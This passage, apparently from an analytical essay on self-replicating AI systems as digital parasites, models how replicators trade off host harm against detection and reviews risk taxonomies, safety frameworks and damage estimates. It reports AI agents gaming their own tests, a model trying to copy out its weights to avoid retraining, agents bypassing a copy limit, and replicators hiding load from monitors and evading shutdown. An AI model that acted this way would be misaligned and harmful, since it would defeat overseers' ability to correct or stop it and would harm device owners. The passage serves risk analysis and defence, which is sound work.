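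The same calculation applies to competition between replicators. The version with the highest *R* can persist with the fewest uninfected machines available, so it eventually leaves too few for its rivals. The ecologist David Tilman found this pattern among species that compete for one resource and called it the R* rule. In *A Biologist’s Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, alexwasburne applies the rule to AI tools that compete for customers and expects small, specialized models to win because they cost less to run. A replicator with a small model would have a similar advantage because more machines could hold it. It would infect more machines, though their owners might notice less of a slowdown.

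### When the trade-off changes

The calculation assumes that harming the host helps the parasite to spread. This is plausible for a weight-based replicator, since setting up each new copy takes many hours of processor time. But some uses of a host, such as mining cryptocurrency, produce no new copies unless the replicator can spend the coins on spreading. If it can't, selection would tend to remove these uses. Other parasites gain from the host's destruction. Hendrycks describes the lancet liver fluke, which makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host.

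Timing matters as well. The formula √(*cm*) applies once the outbreak has settled down. While most vulnerable machines are still free, the winner is the version whose numbers grow fastest, and that growth rate is *B*(*a*) − *a* − *m*. The best level is then

*a* = √(*kc*) − *c*,

which is 0.06 with the numbers above, whatever the rate of routine cleaning. With 1 percent cleaning, this version doubles every 8.7 days, and the version with *a* = 0.02 doubles every 13 days. The rougher version infects fewer machines per copy over its lifetime (2.1 instead of 2.8), but it infects them sooner. A new digital parasite would therefore probably get rougher before it got milder, and defenders might stop it before the milder stage began.

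Sharing a host also favors roughness. Suppose two unrelated replicators use the same machine. If the owner gets rid of both whenever either becomes a nuisance, the second one's harm is simply an extra risk that the first can't control. The best reply to a rival at level *a*₂ is √(*c*(*m* + *a*₂)). When both have made their best reply, each is at

*a* = (*c* + √(*c*² + 4*cm*)) / 2,

or about 0.048 a day with 1 percent cleaning, more than twice the best level for one replicator alone. Both lose by this. Each would infect about 1.7 new machines if both kept to 0.014, but only 1.3 if both go to 0.048. If just one of them holds back, however, the other does better still by using up the machine.

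Copies of one program could avoid this problem, since a shared rule can limit them all. The Toronto worm had a rule that kept a second copy off a machine that already had one. Welchia used a cruder method and deleted Blaster. But having the same weights doesn't guarantee cooperation. In Anthropic's translation experiment, instances of one Claude model with different goals attacked each other. Descendants of one replicator might also treat each other as rivals if they picked up different instructions.

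### Hendrycks's argument and its critics

Hendrycks makes a much broader claim, that selection will favor selfish AI systems in general, including those that people build and sell. He defines selfish behavior as behavior that helps a system's information spread, often at the expense of others. A system can behave this way without intending to be selfish, as the liver fluke does. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

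In his account, most selection comes from competition between companies and between countries. He imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options. It may seldom break the law, but when doing so is profitable, it outperforms the first, and other companies copy it. Careful developers don't solve the problem, because less careful ones can outcompete them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, gives a less obvious example of selfish behavior, in which an AI system helps people build systems that are more intelligent but harder for people to understand.

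In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to this. They accept that AI development can satisfy a minimal definition of natural selection, but they compare it to domesticating animals. Breeders decided which dogs had puppies and favored obedient ones. If people decide which AI systems to copy and prefer obedient, harmless ones, selection may produce those traits, even in a ruthless market.

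Hendrycks's example of web browsers fits the three conditions for natural selection to some extent. Browsers vary, new versions resemble old ones, and popular ones spread at the expense of the rest. Yet this competition mostly gave people faster and safer browsers. When the conditions hold, some traits will spread, but the conditions don't determine which ones. Hendrycks also defines selfishness so broadly that an AI system that takes over someone's job would often count as selfish, which makes his conclusion easier to accept but less alarming.

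His best reply is that buyers can select only for what they can see. An AI system that appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and a buyer under pressure may not look closely. Domestication works when the breeder can tell a tame animal from one that is waiting for an opportunity. The case of the agent that removed the markers from its own test suggests that telling the two apart is difficult with AI systems.

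Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks much less about replicators that have escaped. They agree that feral AI systems, which reproduce without human supervision, could be very dangerous because nobody would be selecting them for obedience. Hendrycks's argument is therefore stronger for parasites on other people's machines than for the commercial systems he mostly writes about.

Even there, selection might be slow. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and that the number of generations matters rather than the time they take. But Anthropic estimated that setting up a model on cheap TV boxes would take 28 to 150 hours, which would allow at most about 310 generations a year, and perhaps fewer than 60. A variant that leaves 10 percent more copies per generation than the rest needs about 72 generations to go from one copy in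 a thousand to half the population. This would take 12 weeks at the faster speed and well over a year at the slower one. A text-based replicator could go through 72 generations in days.

### Parasites that plan and owners who respond

A virus becomes milder through selection, as strains that harm their hosts too much die out and milder ones replace them. An AI agent could reach the same result by reasoning, in an afternoon, if it noticed that it loses machines sooner when it uses them heavily and then used them less. It could also keep its use of a machine from causing harm, for example by working only at night, which would make it truly milder.

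Planning may equally make an agent rougher. An agent with a calculation due on Friday has no use for its hosts on Saturday, so it has as little reason to spare them as a parasite whose hosts are about to be cleaned. An agent may also hide the harm instead of reducing it. Let *u* be how hard a copy uses its host and *h* how readily owners notice the harm and trace it to the replicator. If owners remove it at the rate *hu* because of the harm, and spread depends on *u* as it did on *a*, then the best level of use is

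√(*cm*/*h*).

When *h* = 1, this gives the earlier result. An agent that is four times as hard to detect (*h* = 1/4) does best at twice the level of use. The owner's television is slower than before, but the owner assumes the television itself is at fault. In biology, a parasite that spares its host usually does so by harming it less, so the success of inconspicuous parasites is a better sign for their hosts than the success of inconspicuous agents would be for device owners.

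Defenders can select for milder copies by raising *h*. Doubling it, say with software that warns owners about unexplained processor use, lowers the replicator's best level of use from 0.020 to 0.014 and the share of infected machines from 64 to 41 percent. Routine cleaning favors copies that use more processor time because it removes all copies at the same rate, whereas cleaning triggered by heavy use favors copies that use less. This is a reason to combine routine cleaning with load monitoring, although a replicator that uses too little processor time to be detected could stay on its hosts for years.

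Some responses remove every copy at once. If a few of the more harmful copies disable an emergency line and the manufacturer sends a security update to every device, the update removes the milder copies too. A copy gains nothing from restraint unless the others are also restrained, so selection among copies won't produce it. An agent could foresee the update, but holding back would help only if the others reasoned the same way. Otherwise, it would do better to spread as fast as possible before the update came. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was a response of this kind. It removed the awakened personas of 2025, including those that had done their users some good.

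## How threat models classify harm without intent

Suppose a replicator that nobody controls is running on a few hundred thousand TV boxes and cameras. One copy reaches a small clinic through a camera in the waiting room. It searches the clinic's network for more devices, and its traffic fills the clinic's only internet connection. For a morning, the staff can't open patient records or send prescriptions. Nobody intended the outage, and the replicator gained only one slow camera from the clinic.

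Ordinary software has already caused something similar on a much larger scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how a single update from the security company CrowdStrike led hospitals to cancel surgeries, airlines to stop flights and banks to stop processing transactions. The accident caused more than $5 billion in damage.

How a threat model classifies the clinic case affects what people do about it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, groups together risks that similar safeguards can address. For misuse, it proposes blocking access to dangerous capabilities. For misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, it proposes improving the AI's training and monitoring it as a company would monitor an employee it doesn't trust. Stricter checks on users do nothing about a replicator that has no user, so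 classifying one as misuse can lead people to work on the wrong safeguards.

The description of the clinic case leaves out who started the replicator and whether the replicator foresaw the outage. Several schemes can't be used to classify the case without at least one of these facts, and which fact matters varies by scheme.

### Schemes that ask what the makers intended

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by how they became dangerous. Somebody may have made the system dangerous on purpose or by mistake, its environment may have changed it, or it may have changed itself. Each of these four causes can occur before or after deployment, which gives eight categories.

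Yampolskiy lists worms and viruses under danger created on purpose before deployment, but lists systems that try to get more computing power "at any cost" under mistakes after deployment. The replicator in the clinic is a worm that tries to get more computing power, so it fits both categories. Its category would change again if a copying error had altered it, as probably happened to the worm at Xerox PARC, or if it had rewritten its own instructions. Yampolskiy acknowledges that most of the problems he reports fit several categories, and says he put each one where it was most likely to occur.

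Yampolskiy's categories also describe where a system came from, which may differ from where a particular harm came from. Morris built his worm to break into computers, but the overload came from his mistake about reinfection. Yampolskiy thinks deliberately malicious systems are the most important problem, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault. That is a good argument about the worst system somebody could make, but it doesn't show how often harm will come from systems that nobody meant to be harmful.

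Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, object that this scheme presumes a single intention among a system's creators, when several systems with different purposes may be involved. They sort risks with a series of questions instead. Their scheme covers only harm to society at large, so one clinic is too small, but the same outage at several hundred clinics would probably qualify. The questions are:

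1. Is one group primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the impact was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, they were willfully indifferent. If so, criminals or a state have used the technology as a weapon.

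If a company trained the replicator's open-weight model, volunteers wrote its agent software, and a stranger wrote the prompt that started it, nobody is primarily accountable. Critch and Russell give the 2010 "flash crash" as a real example of this diffuse responsibility. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off US stocks within minutes.

If a single researcher released the replicator as a small experiment, the outage would be classified as "bigger than expected", a type that includes laboratory leaks. The Morris worm would also belong here, since Morris meant it to go unnoticed. Welchia would be "worse than expected", since its creator apparently hoped it would repair computers everywhere. A company would be "willfully indifferent" if it knew its agents were taking over other people's devices and carried on because the product made money.

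None of these four types requires anyone to intend harm, so the clinic case fits this scheme more easily than Yampolskiy's. But its questions are all about the people who made the technology, so an agent that predicted the outage and went ahead gets the same label as one that did not predict it. This does not matter for a fixed program like the Morris worm, which predicts nothing, but for an agent it leaves out whether better information would have prevented the harm.

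Critch and Russell suggest that systems should behave differently, and usually more cautiously, as the number of running copies grows, a remedy that suits replicators. A bot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park does no harm, but a million copies giving the same advice would fill the park. This remedy requires each copy to know roughly how many others exist, and the worms at PARC and in 1988 show how easily that can go wrong.

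### Expected harm and intended harm

The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is a database of risks compiled from existing lists. Its 2026 edition holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository*. They code each risk by its cause (human, AI, or mixed or unclear), whether it was intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

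The repository classifies a risk as intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal. This definition is wider than the one philosophers apply to Bratman's two bombers, which separates means from side effects. If the replicator predicted that clinics would lose their connections and carried on, the outage was intentional under the repository's definition, read literally. Under the philosophers' definition it was unintended, because the replicator's plan would have worked just as well if every clinic had stayed online. Any figure for "unintentional" risks taken from the repository therefore probably leaves out harms that a system foresaw and accepted.

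Risks that an AI causes unintentionally after deployment make up 14 percent of those in the database, and those it causes intentionally after deployment make up 5 percent. The clinic case moves from the first group to the second if the agent saw the outage coming. If a person released the replicator to disrupt clinics, the case belongs to the largest group in the database, deliberate human acts after deployment, at 18 percent. These figures count entries in other people's lists, and the repository doesn't record how likely or serious each risk is.

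Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by timing, and count a product as deployed once end users, and not only developers, are using it. Alibaba's ROME agent mined cryptocurrency during training, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model under test, so both cases happened before deployment. People writing lists of AI risks had paid very little attention to this stage. Only about 2 percent of the risks in the database are ones that an AI causes unintentionally before deployment, and the share for intentional ones is even smaller.

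Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet formally tested whether independent coders would give a new risk the same code. The clinic case would be hard to code consistently, because one coder might reasonably blame the AI and another the person who wrote its prompt.

### One outage under several labels

Google DeepMind divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It chose to group them by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by what happens, such as a cyber attack or loss of human control.

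An investigator could defend classifying the clinic case as misalignment, a mistake, or a structural harm. It looks like misalignment because the agent took over a camera that its developers never wanted it to have. It looks like a mistake because the agent cut off the clinic by misjudging the capacity of the connection. It looks structural if no single copy sent enough traffic to do damage but forty copies in the same building together did, because the harm then came from the interaction of many systems.

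*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* doesn't propose remedies for structural risks, on the grounds that they need their own measures. It also covers only severe harm, meaning harm large enough to damage humanity significantly. A self-driving car crash doesn't count, since fatal crashes already happen regularly, and an outage at one clinic wouldn't either.

For many risks below that level, the researchers recommend releasing the technology in stages, watching for problems and then adding safeguards. That works for a product whose maker can change or withdraw it, but a replicator on stolen devices has no such maker. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that a developer can't decommission a model once its weights are public. The clinic case is too small to call for the precautions, but staged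 release wouldn't work for it because no maker controls the replicator.

Broader categories avoid some of this splitting. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by independent experts with the backing of about thirty governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, so the clinic case would stay in one category whether the agent had miscounted or had escaped its operators' control. But this category also groups very different faults together.

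The security company Trend Micro divides "rogue" AI into malicious, accidental and subverted. A subverted system is a legitimate one that an attacker has turned to other purposes. A self-replicating system that began as an office assistant is subverted if a prompt worm changed its instructions. But if the attacker wanted only free processor time, any outage the system causes is accidental. An incident can therefore need one label for how the system went wrong and another for the harm it did.

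The table shows how four of the schemes classify different versions of the facts, assuming that enough clinics lost their connections for the harm to count as societal.

| What lay behind the outages | Yampolskiy | Critch and Russell | Slattery and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal wanted to disrupt clinics | On purpose | Criminal weaponization | Human, intentional | Misuse |
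| A researcher's small experiment got out | By mistake | Bigger than expected | Human, unintentional | Mistake |
| The agent spread unasked and foresaw the outages | By mistake, or independently | Depends on what its makers expected | AI, intentional | Misalignment |
| The agent spread unasked and didn't foresee them | By mistake, or independently | Depends on what its makers expected | AI, unintentional | Misalignment for the spread, mistake for the outages |
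| Many people's systems interacted | No clear place | Diffusion of responsibility | Other | Structural |

The clinics' experience is the same in every row. Nobody would know which row applied before an investigation, and if the replicator has been copied many times, the evidence needed to tell may no longer exist.

### Schemes that start from the ability to copy

Another way to classify the replicator is by what it can do. Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue of risks for people who write safety standards includes self-proliferation, the ability of a system to copy itself and its components out of its local environment. They note that the process may be started by the model itself or by a malicious actor, for example one who tampers with the model. The entry applies to the clinic case without any information about motive.

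Under their definition, the components a system copies include the model's weights, and the copying may take place within one data center. The Shanghai agents that multiplied on a cluster would therefore count if they were running open-weight models. Alice's agent arguably wouldn't count because it copied only its personality files, so a definition based on capability can exclude some replicators, as one based on intent can.

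Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by type of harm or hazard, and self-proliferation appears twice in this second classification, once under AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and once under dangerous capabilities. Harm in the dangerous capabilities category may come from malicious people, a misaligned system or a plain failure, so the clinic case fits there whatever cause the investigators find. It also fits under multi-agent risks, which cover cascading failures and selection among systems, though only 7 percent of the documents in the repository discuss these risks.

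Grey and Segerie combine the two approaches. They sort risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, but discuss autonomous replication separately, as a dangerous capability. They also list accidents separately, among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other risk more likely and more severe. Under this scheme, the clinic case involves a capability and an amplifier but doesn't clearly fit any of the three causes. Grey and Segerie say that many risks combine several causes or don't fit any category.

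According to Gipiškis and colleagues, the EU's AI Act treats a risk as systemic if it threatens things like public health, safety or fundamental rights and can spread rapidly from one product to others built on it. An outage across many clinics would threaten public health whether or not anyone intended it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must assess. It gives self-replication as one possible source of that risk.

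But the duties fall on the providers of particular models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations for each weight and each token of training text. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that the agent in Anthropic's test installed on simulated devices, has eight billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

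6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. A model can also qualify through its capabilities, so this isn't a complete exemption. Still, a replicator small enough for cheap devices will probably be running a model that the main test doesn't catch.

METR took another approach in 2024 with its "rogue replication" threat model, which Air and colleagues describe as a class of autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. This defines the threat by what agents do, so an observer can check whether an agent qualifies without knowing its intent. The definition is narrower than a list of capabilities because it excludes agents that could copy themselves but never do. A replicator that spreads but does not evade shutdown would be a borderline case.

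### Replication in the companies' safety frameworks

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards a model needs once it has one. The threshold for requiring safeguards depends on what a model can do, regardless of motive. A model that can replicate meets a replication threshold whether the danger comes from a criminal, a misaligned model or a miscount. For a time, both Anthropic and OpenAI had such a threshold.

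Air and colleagues trace how Anthropic and OpenAI changed their treatment of autonomous replication. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first made it a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that a model could reach without needing ASL-3, and version 3.0, in 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to list replication among the capabilities it tracked. Version 2, in 2025, moved it to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer delays its release. Both policies were current as of May 2026.

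OpenAI's reasons follow from the rule it adopted in version 2. It tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most parasitic harm is far less severe. For example, replacing every TV box infected with Kimwolf would cost less than $100 million.

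Another argument for the change is that companies can separately test a model's ability to break into machines, which a replicator usually needs. A company's threshold for its own models also can't stop a replicator that runs on someone else's, such as the open-weight Qwen models in the Palisade tests.

Each of these arguments has a gap. Alice's agent needed only her login and a credit card, not a security flaw, so tests of hacking ability would miss a replicator like it. Open-weight models can already spread without Claude, but Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen far more reliably than Qwen installed itself, so a company can still make replication easier by releasing a model. The companies also relaxed their rules while success rates on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests were rising sharply.

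Grey and Segerie consider replication an existential risk, because a system that copies itself reliably could make the loss of human control permanent. Developers could no longer stop it by monitoring requests to their servers or shutting those servers down. Air and colleagues similarly warn that once copies have left the machines they started on, there is no single way to shut them all down. If they are right, replication meets OpenAI's condition that the harm be irreversible, and the dispute is about whether it would be severe.

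A rule about severe harm from one model also handles small harms to many people poorly. Each clinic, camera owner and internet provider suffers a loss too small for any framework to count, and no company has to add the losses up. Dropping the threshold is defensible if companies judge that today's replicators can't cause a catastrophe. It is harder to defend if they also stop testing for replication, because regular results would show when that judgment was out of date. Continuing the tests and publishing the scores would take little effort, even if no release depended on them.

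### Whether intent belongs in a threat model

The case for including intent is strongest when a threat model is used for prediction. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and co-authors further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Claude then tried to copy its own weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, against 0.5 percent in the control condition. A threat model that listed only the ability to copy weights would have rated the two conditions as equally dangerous, although Claude tried at least 70 times as often in the first.

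Intent also matters for deterrence. According to Air and colleagues, the hardware to run Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that copied itself, costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. That price won't deter anyone from deliberately misusing it, but the prospect of prison might. No penalty will deter an agent that has lost count of its copies, so its developers have to prevent that error with testing and limits. A government can't use a threat model that merges the two cases to decide whether to write a criminal law or a technical standard.

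The clinic will also want to know whether anyone owes it compensation, and courts usually ask what the people responsible knew and wanted. Critch and Russell based their scheme on accountability partly because accountability helps show which policies might work.

But intent is much less useful for predicting how large the damage will be. A network connection fills up at the same number of packets per second whatever the sender intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes several kinds of safety case, or structured argument that a system is safe, and two of them don't depend on the system's intent. One is that the system couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, and the other is that people would notice a harmful action and stop it in time. An argument from incentives, by contrast, has to show that training gave the system the intended goal. The DeepMind researchers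 see no clear way to prove that training covered enough of the situations the system will meet. They also warn that the argument from inability may stop applying soon, which would make safety cases depend more on people noticing harmful actions in time.

A made-up example shows how the two kinds of safeguard compare. Say that in a given year there is a 3 percent chance that somebody releases a replicator on purpose, a 1 percent chance that an agent starts spreading on its own initiative, and a 2 percent chance that one spreads through error. Suppose that only one of these can happen in a year, and that the damage would be *D* in each case. The expected damage is

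(0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02) × *D* = 0.06*D*.

A law that halves the number of deliberate releases lowers the expected damage to 0.045*D*. A measure that halves the damage from any replicator, such as keeping cameras on a separate network from medical records, lowers it to 0.03*D*. The second helps more here because it reduces the damage from all three causes.

Intent affects the size of the harm through what a designer puts into the program. Someone who wants to hurt clinics, for example, can add code that erases their records. An accidental replicator might still be worse in one respect, since nobody would have planned a way to stop it.

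Engineers use bow-tie analysis, which Gipiškis and colleagues describe, to diagram an unwanted event. The event goes in the middle, with its possible causes and the controls that might prevent them on the left, and its effects and the controls that might limit them on the right. In the clinic's case, the event is that copies are running on other people's devices and nobody can stop them. The possible causes are a criminal, a misaligned agent and a miscount, which differ in intent and need different controls. The effects are a clinic without records and a television owner with a higher electricity bill, and protecting them doesn't depend on which cause was responsible.

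Threat models could list intent among the causes of harm instead of asking about it first. Air and colleagues discuss two threat models, people who release AI worms deliberately and agents that replicate on their own initiative. Neither describes a user who tells her agent to copy itself once and then forgets about it, since she isn't attacking anyone and the agent began by doing as she asked. A bow-tie diagram can include her case as another cause on the left without changing the consequences on the right.

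A threat model can leave the cause of a harm blank until more is known. This will often be necessary, because even written descriptions of risk often omit intent. Slattery and colleagues had to code intent as "other" for 30 percent of the risks in their database, mostly because the original documents didn't make clear whether the harm was intentional.

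## How serious the harm could become and what would limit it

A threat model need not specify the cause of the harm, but it does need a rough estimate of how severe the harm could be. The available figures for AI replicators differ by a factor of thousands. Replacing every TV box infected with Kimwolf would cost about $71.5 million, while in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

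In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes at length, Amodei accepts that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and cost little. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more powerful swarm of agents, about as misaligned as that one, could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". But he gave few specifics about how this would happen, as Sabin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Without them, nobody can check the dollar figure. The warning is conjecture, though Amodei sees new models before the public does.

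### Grave harm without malice

A replicator could do serious damage just by being impossible to get rid of. If defenders clean 99.99 percent of two million infected devices, 200 remain infected. If the cleaned devices are still vulnerable and the number of infected devices doubles every three days, it returns to two million in about 40 days. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, warn that a replicator on cheap devices would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to shut off.

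Some ordinary malware already persists this way. Mirai's source code became public, and other people altered it. *Can ISPs help mitigate IoT malware?*, which draws on more than four years of data, still lists Mirai variants among the dominant families of malware on connected devices. A permanent population of AI replicators would cost money to clean up every year, with some chance each year that a copy reaches an emergency line or a hospital ward.

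Critical services could also fail through their suppliers. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. One faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally stopped flights and surgeries, which supports his point about the consequences but doesn't show that an AI system could get into such a supplier. Repairs might be slow where failures matter most, because hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to patch their software, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*.

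Far more capable systems might harm people without breaking into anything, by outbidding them for hardware and electricity. In *Import AI 467*, Clark cites an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if an AI system could do a human software engineer's work on one Nvidia H100 processor, that processor should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. At today's price, such a system would pay about $1.90 an hour for its processor and earn about $28.50. It could cover its own rent and use the surplus to rent 14 more processors.

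Rents would rise as more copies did this, until the surplus disappeared. By then, anyone with a less profitable use for the processors would have lost access to them. Patel expects this to be temporary, because robots would eventually make hardware cheap again. He was writing about AI in general, so applying his estimate to replicators that nobody controls is speculation. A system that pays for everything it uses isn't a parasite, even if people end up worse off.

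### The scenario "Agentic Mess"

Participants in the eighth AI Safety Camp, a research program, wrote "Agentic Mess", a story about how an AI replicator could cause a disaster that nobody wanted. In the story, developers build an agent that can rewrite its own program, and they set it to raise its average score on chess, maths problems and other tests. They add a routine to stop it from running more than one copy of itself. When the agent tries to copy itself, the routine returns an error, which the agent treats as a bug and works around with help from an outside model. Copies soon fill the server. A developer switches the server off, but test results keep arriving, so some copies must be running elsewhere.

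Defenders write detectors and delete many of the copies. Copies that the detectors miss survive, so each round of deletion leaves a population that is harder to find. Companies temporarily switch off access to their large models, and some agents copy medium-sized models onto other machines to keep running. The agents then fight each other for computing power. Online services break down, followed by supply chains and parts of the power supply. The agents also lose machines to run on because of the blackouts. One of the strongest agents helps people repair the networks and ends up controlling most of them.

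This scenario is meant as an example of how people could lose control, not as a prediction. There is much better evidence for its beginning than for its end. Real agents have made more copies than their task required, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident brought down a server they were using. But nobody has seen agents repeatedly improve themselves on stolen machines, and the scenario depends on them doing so faster than defenders can respond.

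The step where companies cut off their models deserves more attention than the blackouts, because it pushes some replicators from the text-based kind to the weight-based kind, which no provider can cut off. People already make this switch. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that in several cases attackers had moved to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards.

### Reasons for doubt

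John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that an AI takeover of the internet is unlikely anytime soon. The smartest current models need huge data centers to run, so they would have few places to copy themselves to. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence makes a similar point about Anthropic's Mythos model in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

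This objection is strong against Amodei's scenario, which requires a very capable swarm on hijacked machines, but much weaker against a milder one. Qwen3.6-27B fits on a single server, and by May 2026 it had copied itself across four countries in under three hours. Sending a file as large as the model might reveal it on a monitored company network, but few households monitor their networks.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, argues that a conventional botnet costs almost nothing to keep running, but an AI swarm needs models and processors. The provider of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computing. He told Sabin that this is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

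A parasitic system can use processors that other people pay for, but home devices give it very little computing power. Anthropic estimates that two million TV boxes have the capacity of at most 40 data-center processors. The limit Lee describes therefore holds unless the system gets into data centers or obtains money. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, imagines an agent that nobody is in a position to shut down because it rents its own servers or runs on the account of someone who hasn't noticed.

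Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, objects that breaking in was trivial in Anthropic's test. He told Engadget that misbehaving agents will struggle to break into well-secured devices. But plenty of real devices are no better defended than the ones in the test. Mirai's early version used only 64 combinations of common usernames and passwords, and still took over large numbers of cameras and routers (字母榜, *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？*, 2026). A replicator might spread widely among cheap devices but hardly at all among well-run ones. If so, Bailey's objection is a better reason to expect limited damage than to expect few copies.

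Bailey also thinks the problem is old. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, although a person had to prepare a version for each. AI could take over that work, so he expects it to change the economics between attackers and defenders without doing anything really new. He seems right about the kind of harm, but that doesn't mean the harm will stay small, because the labor of adapting malware helped limit earlier botnets.

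The claim about the "entire internet" is probably the weakest part of Amodei's warning. Numa Dhamani, who leads machine learning at the security company iVerify, calls such a takeover nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies. But Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". An outbreak could be very expensive without reaching most of the internet's networks.

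The experts agree more about whether small models will learn to copy themselves than about what would happen next. Bailey expects to see self-replicating models. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have started to worry seriously around the summer of 2027. Anthropic's projection is only about half a year earlier.

### What deliberate worms have cost

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), by Halstead and Righetti of the research organization GovAI, gives the most detailed estimates of scale. It covers people who deliberately release worms that erase or encrypt data, so its figures don't transfer directly to accidents.

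Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, both in 2017. Both worms could have done more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, though it also did severe harm elsewhere. They think such worms could have caused something like $100 billion in damage with modest changes. Amodei's figure is larger than their worst case.

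Their model divides the risk into how many people could make such a worm, how many would want to release one, and how much damage it would do. The main obstacle is getting what they call an elite exploit, which has to work without the victim clicking on anything, give the attacker a high level of control, and affect widely used software. WannaCry and NotPetya both used leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed.

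Between July 2025 and January 2026, researchers surveyed 17 to 21 security experts and successful forecasters in each round. Respondents had to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. Under those assumptions, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

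Halstead and Righetti call these numbers order-of-magnitude guides. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think they look conservative.

The model would need two changes to cover unintended harm. Nobody has to want the outbreak, so the willingness term would be replaced by the chance that an agent spreads without being asked to or that an experiment escapes. There is little evidence on that chance. The damage per outbreak should also usually be lower, because a parasite gains nothing from erasing its hosts' data.

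An elite exploit matters just as much as before, though. Without one, a replicator is mostly limited to machines that their owners left unsecured. With one, it could reach hospitals and software companies, where even an overloaded network is expensive. Some of NotPetya's cost also fell outside the country its makers targeted. An accidental outbreak that costs billions is therefore conceivable once such exploits are easy to make. Losses of hundreds of billions would require something more, such as several major suppliers failing at once.

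### Patching

Early in an outbreak, the number of copies shrinks if

*b*(1 − *v*) < *m*.

Here *b* is the initial infection rate from the growth equation, *v* is the share of vulnerable machines that their owners have since fixed, and *m* is the rate at which owners remove copies. Patching raises *v*, and most other measures raise *m*.

Patching works against weight-based replicators, but with something like the Toronto worm, a machine counts toward *v* only if it has no usable flaw left. Removing a common flaw at the factory helps. The UK has banned easily guessable default passwords on connected devices, a rule that would have stopped Mirai's original method. Devices already in people's homes are harder to fix, and a company that ships a TV box with an open administration port seems unlikely to issue careful updates later.

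For text-based replicators, a patch is a change to the agent software or to the model. The change can be very effective, as OpenClaw's sandbox was in the tests, but only if people switch it on. Both text-based and weight-based replicators can keep spreading when people don't use available fixes.

### Quarantine by internet providers

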